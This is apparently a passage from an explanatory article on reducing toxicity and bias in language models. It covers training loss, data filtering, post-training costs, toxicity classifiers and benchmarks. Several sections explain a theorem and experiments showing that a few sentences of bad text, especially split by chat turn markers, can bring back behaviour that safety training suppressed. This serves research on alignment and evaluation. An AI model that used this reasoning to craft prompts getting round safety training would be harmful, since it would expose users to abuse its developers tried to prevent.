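# Training language models to predict text well without writing toxic or biased text

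## What is a language model trained to do, and what counts as toxic or biased text?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each word or part of a word that could come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers train them on enormous quantities of human writing, most of it from the web, which includes insults, slurs, threats and prejudice as well as encyclopedias and schoolwork. A model that gets better at predicting all this writing tends to get better at producing the insults and prejudice too. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to train a model that predicts text well without writing text that is toxic (roughly, rude or hateful) or biased (systematically different in how it treats social groups).

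### Predicting the next token

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Their basic operation is next-token prediction, in which the model takes the tokens so far and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the vocabulary is reduced to four words and the model is given the phrase "So long and thanks for". It gives a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". Any model that predicts tokens this way can also be used to write text. A program draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the phrase, and runs the model again on the longer phrase.

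Training needs no teacher, because the right answer is whatever token the human author wrote next. The training program looks up the probability the model gave to that token and takes its negative logarithm. If the author wrote "all", the loss is $-\ln 0.44$, or about 0.82. If the author wrote "that", the loss is about 2.53, since the model thought "that" unlikely. The average over a text of $T$ tokens is the log loss:

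$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

Here $w_t$ is the token at position $t$ in the text, and the loss is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. After each batch of text, the program slightly adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to lower the loss.

Perplexity is the exponential of the log loss, and it is easier to picture. Suppose the model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.25. The loss is $-\ln 0.25$, about 1.39 nats. If the loss were 1.39 on every token, the perplexity would be $e^{1.39}$, or about 4, meaning the model would be as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. A model that gives 0.5 to one correct token and 0.125 to the next also averages 1.39 nats, so its perplexity is also 4. Lower is better on both measures. Jurafsky and Martin warn that perplexities are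 hard to compare between models that split text into tokens differently. This matters here because many detoxification experiments use the rise in perplexity to report how much worse the model becomes at predicting text.

Many kinds of knowledge help a model predict words. Jurafsky and Martin list some sentences whose last word a model might have to predict. A model can learn a little arithmetic from "The square root of 4 is 2" and some literary history from a sentence saying who wrote *A Room of One's Own*. Their list also includes "The professor said that he", and a model trained on enough sentences like that may come to associate professors with men. The loss has the same form in all these cases and contains no term for truth, fairness or decency.

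### From raw text to assistant

Pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, teaches a model to predict the next token in general text. Most developers do not disclose exactly what text they use. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is an exception, with all its data public. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Automatic rules removed spam and adult sites on a blocklist, along with pages that were too short, too long, too repetitive or not in English, leaving 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. Small classifiers then sorted the remaining pages by topic and scored them for quality. The final mix, which also included academic papers, code and some other sources, contained 5.93 trillion tokens, about three quarters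 of them from web pages.

Nobody reads all of Olmo 3's training data, which would take a person more than 37,000 years at 300 tokens a minute, day and night. The dataset is not unusually large. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) lists open models pretrained on 4 to 36 trillion tokens. Ji, Goldstein and Lohn (2023), in *Controlling Large Language Model Outputs*, note that even developers generally lack a full view of what is in their own datasets. People write the rules and choose the examples for the classifiers, and software then accepts or rejects each document. These filters may also select for something other than the absence of toxicity or bias. The Olmo team trained its quality classifier to distinguish text resembling chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations from ordinary web text, so a prejudiced page that was fluent and well organised could presumably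 score quite well.

Pretraining produces a base model, though some developers, including the Olmo team, first add a shorter "midtraining" stage on more specialised text. A base model continues documents. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add five more questions, as an exam paper would. Given the opening of an angry forum thread, it will probably continue in the same angry tone, and even harmless prompts can lead a model to produce hate speech. Most of the training budget goes to building the base model, which took over 90% of the computation for Olmo 3, according to Ettinger and colleagues.

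Post-training turns the base model into something like an assistant. It usually begins with more next-token prediction, this time on examples of instructions and good responses. Next, the model is trained on preferences. The developer supplies two replies to the same request, one marked as better, and training makes the better one more probable. In the textbook's example, someone asks how to embezzle money. The accepted reply is a refusal with a warning that embezzlement is a felony, while the rejected reply begins with fake expense reports. In a further stage, called reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a scoring system rewards the good ones.

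Post-training uses very little data compared with pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports 45 billion tokens of post-training for Olmo 3, against 5.93 trillion for pretraining, and 37.5 billion against 8 trillion for SmolLM3, another open model. Both ratios are under 1%. So by the time a developer starts training a model to behave well, the model has already spent nearly all of its training learning to continue text from the web.

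### Toxicity

The standard definition of toxicity comes from Perspective, a free classifier run by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Perspective counts a comment as toxic if it is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make people leave a discussion. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service, but the definition will probably remain in use. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) uses essentially the same wording in its instructions to the language models that now label comments.

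The part of the definition about leaving the discussion is questionable. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) cites research in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there, which suggests that some toxic text keeps readers engaged. Whether a comment drives people away depends on who is reading, so a definition based on that effect treats a reaction that varies between readers as a property of the text.

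Toxicity is also broader than hate speech, which attacks people over a protected characteristic such as race or religion. A profane rant about a parking ticket can be toxic without being hate speech. Some researchers define toxicity even more broadly. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026), for example, counts biased statements as toxic content, and acknowledges that the concept is complex and subjective. Most experiments avoid the question of definition by counting text as toxic when a given classifier scores it above some threshold.

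Wherever the exact boundary lies, a reader can usually point to the offending passage. Rauh, Mellor and colleagues (2022), in *Characteristics of Harmful Text*, call this an instance harm, meaning that a single output, such as a slur, does damage by itself. Sometimes the reader needs a little of the surrounding text to judge. "They should all be killed" sounds like a threat, but not if the previous sentence was about computer experiments with a bug in them.

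### Bias

Bias often can't be seen in a single output. Rauh and colleagues contrast a slur with the sentence "he was a doctor", which harms nobody by itself. If a model makes doctors male more often than any other gender when the prompt doesn't specify gender, the pattern may still be harmful. They call this a distributional harm, and it can be found only by collecting many outputs and counting how often the pattern appears.

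Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, asked ten models for the opening of a story about a person in a given job, 75 times for each of 106 jobs, and inferred each main character's gender from the name. The models heavily favoured women, who made up at least 80% of the main characters in 35 of the jobs, while men did so in only 5. GPT-2 XL, a much older model with little or no modern post-training, made 82% of its main characters male. Yet in all ten newer models, the ranking of jobs from most male to most female matched human ratings of gender stereotypes more closely than it matched US employment figures.

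Whether those models are biased against men or in favour of old stereotypes depends on the comparison. They write about more women than either an even split or the labour market would predict, but the relative order of the jobs is still the stereotyped one. A claim of bias needs a reference point, and people disagree about which one is right. The answer can also change with the test. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) looked at the pronouns that 22 models chose for different occupations, and found the familiar pattern of "he" in male-typed jobs and "she" in female-typed ones.

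Researchers can also look for bias in the probabilities a model assigns to the next token, without having it generate whole stories. The 2023 survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* describes comparing the likely next tokens after "The man was known for" and "The woman was known for". The model has learned which words tend to follow which, and some of those patterns are stereotypes.

Harmful associations also seem to be widely shared among models. *StereoTales* (2026) used statistical tests to find these associations in stories from 23 models in ten languages, then checked whether different models produced them in different languages. It found no detectable difference between the models. One would expect this if the associations came from text that all the models learned from, but the test can't establish their source.

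### One objective for two tasks

The developer wants the model to be good at a primary task, predicting text, and bad at a side task, producing toxic or biased text. Next-token prediction trains the model on both tasks at once.

Suppose the training data includes a forum post with a slur in it. Raising the probability of the slur in that context lowers the loss, so training raises it, and the model becomes slightly more likely to write the slur in similar contexts. The same post may also teach the model something about sarcasm, informal grammar, or football, and the training objective does not separate these lessons from the slur. The problem is worse for bias, because there may be no offending post. A model can learn a habit of making doctors male from millions of sentences that no one would object to.

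A model can be "bad at the side task" in two senses. It can have a low propensity for toxic text, meaning that it rarely writes such text in ordinary use. Or, more strictly, it can lack the ability, meaning that it can't write toxic text even when someone asks it to or trains it to. For insults, most developers would accept low propensity. They may even want the model to keep some of the ability, since a model that moderates comments has to recognize abuse. For dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a weapon, low propensity seems much less reassuring.

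Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) describe an earlier version of the problem in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, a survey of 18 open challenges. They argue that pretrained models misbehave chiefly because developers train them to imitate huge datasets that contain undesirable text. Enlarging a dataset increases its harmful content in proportion, and the datasets are far too big to audit by hand. Some disturbing material also can't sensibly be removed, because a model that has never read about slavery or genocide would lack a good deal of historical knowledge.

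In the survey, Anwar and colleagues were also pessimistic about repairs after pretraining. Fine-tuned models keep unwanted abilities, which a small amount of further training or a carefully chosen prompt can bring back, and methods for changing one specific behaviour were underexplored in 2024. They also asked whether developers could build "savants", models that excel in some domains while remaining "selectively ignorant" of others. They suspected that changing pretraining would be more promising for this than removing knowledge later, but worried that taking knowledge out might weaken a model more broadly.

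### Where a developer can intervene

Ji and colleagues grouped the common controls of 2023 into edits to pretraining data, two kinds of post-training, and filters on prompts and outputs, and judged them "more like sledgehammers than scalpels". Later research has put more effort into the training objective and the network itself. That gives five places to act:

- The data. Developers can remove, rewrite or add documents before the model learns from them.
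- The objective. The model still reads the toxic text, but the developer changes what it learns from it, for instance by marking each passage as good or bad and asking only for the good kind in use.
- The network. The developer limits which parts of the model a given kind of text can change, in the hope of removing those parts later.
- Post-training. Examples, preferences and rewards shift what the finished base model tends to write.
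- Generation. Software changes the model's internal activity or its output probabilities while it writes, or blocks a bad reply before the user sees it.

The choice between filtering the pretraining data, post-training the model, and filtering its output is partly about money. Training the base model for the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model took about 47 days on as many as 1,024 high-end chips, while post-training took about nine days. A developer who filters the data badly may have to pay for pretraining again to fix it. Post-training and output filters are much cheaper to revise, but by then the model has already learned from the toxic text.

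## Does avoiding toxic text have to cost predictive accuracy?

A model that avoids toxic text must predict a little worse on any collection of text that includes some. Making toxic text rare barely reduces accuracy, while removing the model's ability to write it reduces accuracy thousands of times more, at least as measured by the training loss.

### The best predictor is as toxic as its data

Let $P$ be the distribution that the training documents come from, and let $Q$ be the distribution that the model assigns to documents. The model's average loss on a document splits into two parts:

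$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\left[-\ln Q(x)\right] = H(P) + \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The entropy $H(P)$ measures how unpredictable the text is, and it is the same for every model. The KL divergence is the extra loss from predicting with $Q$ when the text comes from $P$. It is never negative, and it is zero only when $Q$ and $P$ are identical. So if 2% of the documents are toxic, the model with the lowest possible loss will write a toxic document 2% of the time when it has no prompt. A model that writes them more or less often than that has a higher loss.

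Some early experiments fit this picture. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) compared models from the AI company Anthropic that ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Each model wrote 25 continuations, up to 20 tokens long, for each of 1,000 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a standard test collection. Half the openings were toxic and half were not. An automatic classifier scored the continuations for toxicity. Average toxicity rose steadily with model size on both kinds of opening. Measures based on the worst of the 25 continuations, or on a fixed cut-off, were noisier.

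Toxicity plausibly rose with model size because the small models had not yet learned to reproduce all the abuse in their data. If so, the rise should stop at the rate of toxicity in the data, which a perfect predictor would match. The trend also depended on how the researchers used the models. Toxicity fell when they put 14 sample conversations with a polite assistant before each opening and asked for a non-toxic completion. On toxic openings, it fell most for the largest models. The rise with size is therefore a finding about unmodified base models in 2021, and is weak evidence about the assistants people use now.

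### Four things a developer may want

Low propensity and lack of ability are two of four things that a developer might want:

- The model rarely writes toxic text when nothing in the prompt invites it.
- The model does not continue a toxic passage that someone gives it.
- The model cannot write toxic text even when someone asks for it or trains the model further.
- The model can still recognise toxic text.

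A few clean test replies are weak evidence for any of the first three. A model can refuse in the one reply a tester sees and still have a noticeable probability of giving a harmful one, so *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) proposes measuring the total probability of all harmful continuations of a prompt, up to a given length. If that probability is 1%, a single test has a 99% chance of looking fine, but somebody who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful reply.

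A model that cannot write toxic text may also be worse at recognising it. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) trained one copy of a Llama model on statements showing a bad behaviour and another on statements showing its opposite. They then classified new statements by which copy gave them the higher probability, and were typically right more than 95% of the time. The behaviours were traits and opinions, such as agreeableness or opposition to immigration, but the same method should work for insults. A model that can write both kinds of text can therefore recognise toxic text with little extra work. A model that predicts abuse badly lacks one of the two accurate predictions this method needs, though it might still learn to recognise abuse from labelled examples.

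For bias, the aim would have to be a constraint on the whole distribution of outputs.

### What each aim costs

Suppose that every document is either wholly toxic or wholly benign and has 1,000 tokens. In the data 2% of documents are toxic, and the developer gets the model to give them a total probability of 0.2%. Within each class, the model's predictions stay as they were. The extra loss per document is

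$$0.02 \ln \frac{0.02}{0.002} + 0.98 \ln \frac{0.98}{0.998} \approx 0.046 - 0.018 = 0.028 \text{ nats}$$

or about 0.00003 nats per token. Perplexity would rise by about 0.003%, which no ordinary experiment could detect. The negative term is there because the probability taken from toxic documents goes to benign ones, so the model predicts benign documents slightly better than before. A developer who tested only on benign text would see a tiny improvement.

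If a model gives toxic documents a probability of exactly zero, a single toxic document in the test data makes its loss infinite. But cutting their probability to one in a million adds only 0.18 nats of loss per document, so a developer can get very close to zero while barely reducing predictive accuracy.

A model that avoids continuing toxic passages loses more predictive accuracy than one that makes toxic documents rare, because its loss increases at every toxic sentence. If a toxic document has 50 sentences, and at the start of each the model gives only a 1% probability to continuing in the same vein, each sentence adds $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats, for a total of 230 nats per toxic document. Averaged over all documents, that is about 0.005 nats per token, more than 150 times the increase from making toxic documents rare.

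Now suppose the developer destroys the ability, so that the loss on every toxic token rises by 3 nats. Perplexity on toxic text goes up twentyfold. Since toxic tokens are 2% of the total, the average loss rises by 0.06 nats per token, about 2,000 times the increase from the first change, and overall perplexity rises by 6%. The model still predicts benign text exactly as well as before, so the whole increase comes from text that the developer doesn't want it to write. The increase counts as worse performance only because the training objective weights all tokens equally.

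Post-training pushes models towards the cheapest of these changes. A common recipe scores each reply with a reward and subtracts a penalty, $\lambda$ times the KL divergence between the new model and the base model. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, start from the known solution to this problem:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}}{Z(x)}$$

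Here $r$ is the reward for reply $y$ to prompt $x$, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. If the reward is −1 for a toxic reply and 0 for any other, the probability of every toxic reply shrinks by the same factor, and the relative probabilities within the toxic and non-toxic groups don't change. With $\lambda$ at about 0.43, a toxic share of 2% becomes 0.2%, as in the example.

This divergence runs in the opposite direction from the extra loss on the data. It averages over what the new model writes, so text the model never writes drops out of the sum. Deleting the toxic 2% would make the divergence only $\ln(1/0.98)$, or 0.02 nats, whereas it would make the extra loss on the data infinite. The best solution still never deletes the toxic text, because $e^{r/\lambda}$ is above zero for any finite reward and any positive $\lambda$. Results from real systems are at least consistent with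 this. Dutt (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, tested a range of models with safety filters on adversarial prompts and found that filtering with more computation reduced the rate of harmful outputs, but the rate levelled off above zero.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also calculated the largest possible reward gain for a given divergence from the base model and compared real methods with that limit. Drawing several replies and keeping the one with the highest reward came close to it. Three standard training algorithms fell well short, so post-training in practice moves a model further from its base than the reward gain requires.

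### Why the cheap change is weak

Making toxic documents rare doesn't change the model's predictions within toxic text. Once a passage is clearly toxic, the model continues it as fluently as before, including when a user supplies the passage.

To see how this works, think of the training text as a mixture of sources, such as encyclopedias and abusive forums. The model does not know which source $s$ it is reading, so the best prediction averages over all of them:

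$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_s p(s \mid x_{<t})\; p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, s)$$

The context $x_{<t}$ is evidence about the source. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same equation to argue for a model with a separate control channel, because otherwise whoever writes the context decides which source the model infers.

By Bayes' rule, the odds that the source is toxic equal the prior odds multiplied by how much likelier the context is in toxic text than in benign text. The model that gives toxic documents a prior of 0.2% starts with odds of 1 to 499. If a user writes an opening that is 1,000 times likelier in toxic text, the odds become about 2 to 1, and the probability of a toxic source rises to 67%. Ten words that are each twice as likely in toxic text would be enough. Without the tenfold cut in the prior, the probability would have been 95%.

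Lowering the prior further helps only a little. The prior would have to be about one in 100,000 to keep the probability below 1% after that opening, and ten more words of the same kind would then raise the probability to 91%. Each tenfold cut in the prior means the user has to write only three or four more such words to reach the same probability.

### A theorem about prompts

Wolf and colleagues turned this reasoning into a theorem. They gave every sentence a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for some behaviour, such as politeness, and wrote the model as a mixture of an ill-behaved and a well-behaved component:

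$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

The weight $\alpha$ is the prior of the bad component, before any prompt. The theorem makes two assumptions about that component:

1. After every possible prompt, the expected score of its next sentence is at most $\gamma$, a negative number.
2. After any number of sentences drawn from $P_-$, the two components still disagree about the next one, with an average KL divergence of more than $\beta$ nats.

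Then for any $\varepsilon$ above zero, there is a prompt that brings the expected score of the whole model below $\gamma + \varepsilon$, and its length in sentences is

$$n = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \ln 4\right)$$

The proof builds the prompt by drawing sentences from the bad component. Each sentence adds more than $\beta$ nats of evidence on average, so the odds for $P_-$ grow by a factor of about $e^\beta$ per sentence. After $\ln(1/\alpha)/\beta$ sentences, this growth cancels out the bad component's small prior. The good component's influence then shrinks exponentially. The other two terms in the formula give the length of extra text needed to get within $\varepsilon$ of the bad component's score.

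With $\beta = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives an attack length of two sentences when $\alpha = 0.002$ and five when $\alpha$ is one in a billion. Other defences also add little protection under these assumptions. If the developer draws $k$ replies and shows only the best-behaved one, the user needs $\ln(k)/\beta$ more sentences, or about 1.4 for a thousand replies. A polite preset prompt lengthens the attack roughly in proportion to the prompt's length.

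### Do real models fit the assumptions?

Assuming that a model can be split into two components is harmless, since any distribution can be written as a mixture in many ways. The assumption that the bad component stays bad after every prompt is much less plausible. People who post abuse also write ordinary text such as recipes, so a component learned from their writing would presumably complete a recipe without abuse. But the proof uses this assumption only for the prompts it constructs, so the bad component would only need to stay bad after text like its own.

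It is also doubtful that every sentence adds the same amount of evidence, since a reader learns less about the source from the fiftieth insult than from the first. Wolf and colleagues show that the argument still holds if the disagreement between the components shrinks as a power of the prompt's length, provided it shrinks slowly enough for the total evidence to grow without limit. Attacks then still exist but need more text.

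This weaker version has decent experimental support. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of answers from a person with a particular trait, such as psychopathy, and measured how often the model answered in character. They modelled the log-odds of an in-character answer as a starting value plus a term proportional to $N^{1-a}$, where $N$ is the number of examples and $a$ makes the evidence accumulate more slowly than in the main theorem. The model's behaviour changed slowly, then abruptly, then levelled off, and the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with behaviour in held-out settings. This is weaker evidence than the correlation suggests, because the formula has four adjustable numbers for each trait, including one for steering, and a smooth S-shaped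 curve is easy to fit with that many.

Wolf and colleagues tested their theorem on Llama 2 13B chat. Nobody can extract a model's true components, so they trained a copy to behave badly and drew prompts from it. They estimated $\ln(1/\alpha)$ at between 18 and 30, which puts the prior $\alpha$ between one in 66 million and one in 10 trillion, and $\beta$ at between 5 and 20. In the main experiment, these estimates implied that a prompt of about three sentences would be enough to make the chat model give bad replies, and it did begin to do so at around that length.

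The layout of the prompt mattered too. When the bad statements followed one another as plain text, the chat model continued to behave well, so reliably that the researchers used it as their stand-in for the good component. It behaved badly when chat turn markers separated the statements. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees only that some prompt works, but it suggests that the amount of bad text is only part of the explanation.

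Researchers also disagree about whether models weigh evidence in this way. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Post-training lowered the estimated prior of harmful behaviour, but a prompt with enough harmful examples still brought the behaviour back, as the mixture picture predicts. However, curves with no Bayesian interpretation fitted the data about as well, so Arora and colleagues do not claim that models are Bayesian. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, concluded that they are not. When the order of examples doesn't matter, data that a Bayesian learner generates from its own predictions should not shift those predictions on average, and Falck and colleagues found that language models violate this rule. The mixture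 is probably best treated as a rough description that gets the direction and abruptness of the change right but is not reliable for exact prompt lengths.

The assumption that matters most for training is that the weight $\alpha$ is fixed. If $P$ contains $\alpha P_-$, then $P(x)$ is at least $\alpha P_-(x)$ for every text $x$. The model's total loss on a toxic text of any length can therefore exceed that of the bad component $P_-$ by at most $\ln(1/\alpha)$, which is 6.2 nats when $\alpha$ is 0.002. A model that has only made toxic documents rare satisfies this bound, but a model that loses 3 extra nats on every toxic token does not, because its excess loss reaches 3,000 nats after 1,000 tokens. A model that lowers the probability of toxic text again at every sentence also violates the bound, because its excess loss grows with the length of the text.

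So the theorem applies to methods that reduce the weight of toxic text but leave the model's knowledge of how to write it in place. Wolf and colleagues describe the result as covering any behaviour that has a nonzero probability within their framework, but a small probability for individual toxic sentences does not guarantee a component that stays toxic over a long passage. A model whose ability to write toxic text has been damaged might still have a cruder bad component that a prompt could bring out, but it would not write the fluent abuse that the original model could.

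### Where real costs come from

Nothing in the arithmetic so far makes a model worse at predicting benign text. If a developer could label every document correctly and set each probability separately, they could make toxic text as rare as they liked, and the model would predict all other text slightly better. When detoxifying a real model damages its other abilities, the cause must be something the arithmetic leaves out.

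Labels are never perfect, but labelling mistakes harm prediction much less when training changes only how often a kind of text appears than when it removes the model's ability to write it. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of toxic documents but also flags 5% of benign ones. Because benign documents are so much more common, 73% of the flagged documents are benign. If the developer cuts the probability of flagged documents tenfold, the toxic share of the model's output falls to 0.4%, rather than the 0.2% that perfect labels would give, and the loss on benign text rises by only about 0.00006 nats per token. If the developer instead destroys the model's ability to predict flagged text, raising the loss on that text by 3 nats per token, the loss on benign text as a whole rises by 0.15 nats per token and its perplexity by 16%.

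Optimizing more strongly against a faulty score makes the results worse. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that the gap between training on an imperfect reward and training on the ideal one grows exponentially with the size of the reward's errors, and also as the penalty $\lambda$ shrinks. Averaging several reward models helps if their errors are independent, but not if they share them, and toxicity classifiers trained on similar comments may well share some.

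Benign documents can also contain toxic language. A court report may quote a threat word for word, and a novel about segregation will probably contain slurs. If such words make up one token in 10,000 of benign text and the model's loss on each rises by 10 nats, the average loss on that text rises by only 0.001 nats per token. A model can therefore become bad at predicting texts that discuss abuse with almost no change in its average loss.

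The losses in accuracy that are hardest to calculate arise because a network uses the same weights for many kinds of text. An update meant to reduce insults may therefore worsen predictions of other text. The arithmetic leaves this out because it assumes that a developer can change one prediction without affecting the rest. In principle the update could also improve other predictions, since a small network that uses less of its capacity on abuse has more left for other text.

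Researchers call the capability a model loses when developers make it safer the "alignment tax". *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) defines it as the loss at a fixed level of safety, so that a method can't appear to have a low tax just because it achieves less safety. Sometimes a model gains capability instead. When Askell and colleagues put their polite sample conversations in front of programming problems, the smaller models did worse, but the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better. The same conversations slightly reduced the accuracy of models of all sizes on a test of predicting the last word of a passage. After reviewing later evidence, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other.

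## How are toxicity and its cost measured, and how far can the measures be trusted?

Researchers usually measure toxicity by having a classifier score samples of a model's writing, and measure the side effects of reducing it by how much worse the model predicts ordinary text. Classifier scores can distinguish a very toxic model from a mildly toxic one, but they become unreliable when toxic outputs are rare. A model that predicts text only slightly worse on average may also predict particular kinds of text much worse.

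### How a classifier scores text

Perspective takes a short text and returns a number between 0 and 1. Jigsaw trained it on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites, so a high score means the text resembles comments people labelled toxic. Most researchers count a score above 0.5 as toxic. Under Perspective's public definition, a toxic comment is both rude and likely to make people leave a discussion, but according to Hartmann and colleagues, the annotators could apply the label when only one was true.

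*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) treats a score of 0.9 as a 90% probability that the text is toxic, because Jigsaw calibrated the scores. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw calibrated them on a dataset that was half toxic and half not, which no real collection resembles. The rarer toxic text is, the lower the probability that a given score implies. In an evenly split dataset, a score of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. If only 2% of texts are toxic, the prior odds are 1 to 49 instead of 1 to 1, so the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 49, or a probability of about 16%.

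Perspective is also less accurate on text written by models. In RealToxicityPrompts, three of the researchers judged the toxicity of 100 web documents and 100 GPT-2 outputs, and agreed with Perspective on 88% of the documents but only 80% of the outputs. Jigsaw built Perspective for comments, and its scores don't take into account who wrote a text, to whom, or in reply to what. It also scored only the first 501 characters of each input, so it could miss abuse further down a long page unless researchers split the page up.

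Particular words strongly affect Perspective's toxicity score. An early version rated "I am a gay man" as toxic, while hateful statements that avoid slurs often get low scores. A model could therefore do well on a test that relies on Perspective and still write a lot of implied hate. *ToxiGen* (2022) provides material to test for this second weakness, with over 274,000 sentences about 13 minority groups, written by a language model and balanced between benign statements and hate that is mostly implied. In a sample, human readers took 90.5% of the machine-written sentences for human writing. Further training on the dataset improved existing hate classifiers on three collections of human-written text.

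Perspective is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw stopped accepting access requests after February and offers users no direct help moving to another tool. Many researchers and companies relied on it. Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers that used it to filter pretraining data and 61 that used it to evaluate language models. Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023) reported that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used it.

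The replacements also have problems. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data and so reflects Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. OpenAI can change the model behind its moderation service without changing the name. Newer "guard" models such as Llama Guard let users define harmful text themselves, which helps with context but means that two laboratories may be measuring different things.

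### RealToxicityPrompts

Gehman and colleagues built their test collection from 100,000 sentences in OpenWebText, a set of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Toxic sentences are rare, so they took 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's range of toxicity scores. They used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. About 22,000 of these prompts scored as toxic by themselves.

A model writes 25 short continuations of each prompt, and Perspective scores them. If $s_{ij}$ is the score of continuation $j$ of prompt $i$, the expected maximum toxicity over $N$ prompts is

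$$\text{EMT} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{1 \le j \le 25} s_{ij}$$

The second measure, toxicity probability, is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations counts as toxic. Both measures describe how toxic the worst of many continuations is likely to be.

In the best-known result, each of the five models that Gehman and colleagues tested, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, wrote at least one toxic continuation for between 44% and 60% of the harmless prompts. GPT-2 did so for 47% of them. It would reach that figure if each continuation, whatever the prompt, had a one-in-40 chance of being toxic, so the 47% doesn't mean that about half of its continuations were toxic.

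At least 28,000 of the 78,000 harmless prompts are the opening halves of toxic sentences, because half of the original sentences scored above 0.5 but only 22,000 prompts did. Some end with an open quotation mark or a phrase such as "full of", which leaves an obvious place for an insult. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how often a base model continues innocent-looking text with abuse in everyday use.

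Gehman and colleagues also looked for the source of the toxicity. Perspective rated 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training data as toxic, although OpenAI had excluded some offensive Reddit communities. At least 40,000 of the documents had been shared on r/The_Donald, a forum that Reddit had quarantined.

They then tried several ways of detoxifying GPT-2. The table gives the toxicity probability for each.

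| Method | Harmless prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 87% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity with a toxicity classifier (PPLM) | 17% | 49% |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 22% | 58% |
| Raising the probability of tokens associated with non-toxic text | 39% | 79% |
| Blocking a list of offensive words | 42% | 81% |
| Further training on text labelled toxic or non-toxic | 43% | 84% |

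Blocking offensive words reduced toxicity surprisingly little, which suggests that most of the toxicity did not depend on the listed words. PPLM's lead is less certain than it looks, because the researchers drew only 10 continuations per prompt from it, rather than 25. They drew fewer because PPLM took 14 seconds to write each one, compared with 0.2 seconds for plain GPT-2. A set of 10 is less likely to include a toxic continuation than a set of 25, so unless the reported figures correct for this, PPLM may be no better than further training.

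### The same text can get a different score

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, often without announcing it. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023 (*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, 2023). The text had not changed, but the number of prompts scored as toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. Of the 25,000 sentences that Gehman and colleagues had placed in the most toxic quarter, only about 5,000 would still have belonged there.

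Old scores can therefore make comparisons between models misleading. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark that was only about six months old, and one OpenAI model, text-curie-001, moved from 35th place to 23rd. They also rescored the outputs of UDDIA, a detoxification method published a few months earlier, and its expected maximum toxicity dropped from 33.2% to 23.6%. A researcher comparing a new method with UDDIA's published figure could have reported an improvement of almost ten points that came entirely from the classifier. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring every model's outputs at the same time. After December 31, nobody will be able to do this with Perspective, but Hartmann and colleagues have saved its scores for 5.9 million texts, which gives future classifiers a fixed baseline.

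### When human readers disagree

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, checked whether better scores meant less toxic writing. They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web text, and compared three methods:

- Training-data filtering. They removed documents that Perspective scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05 and trained a new model on the rest.
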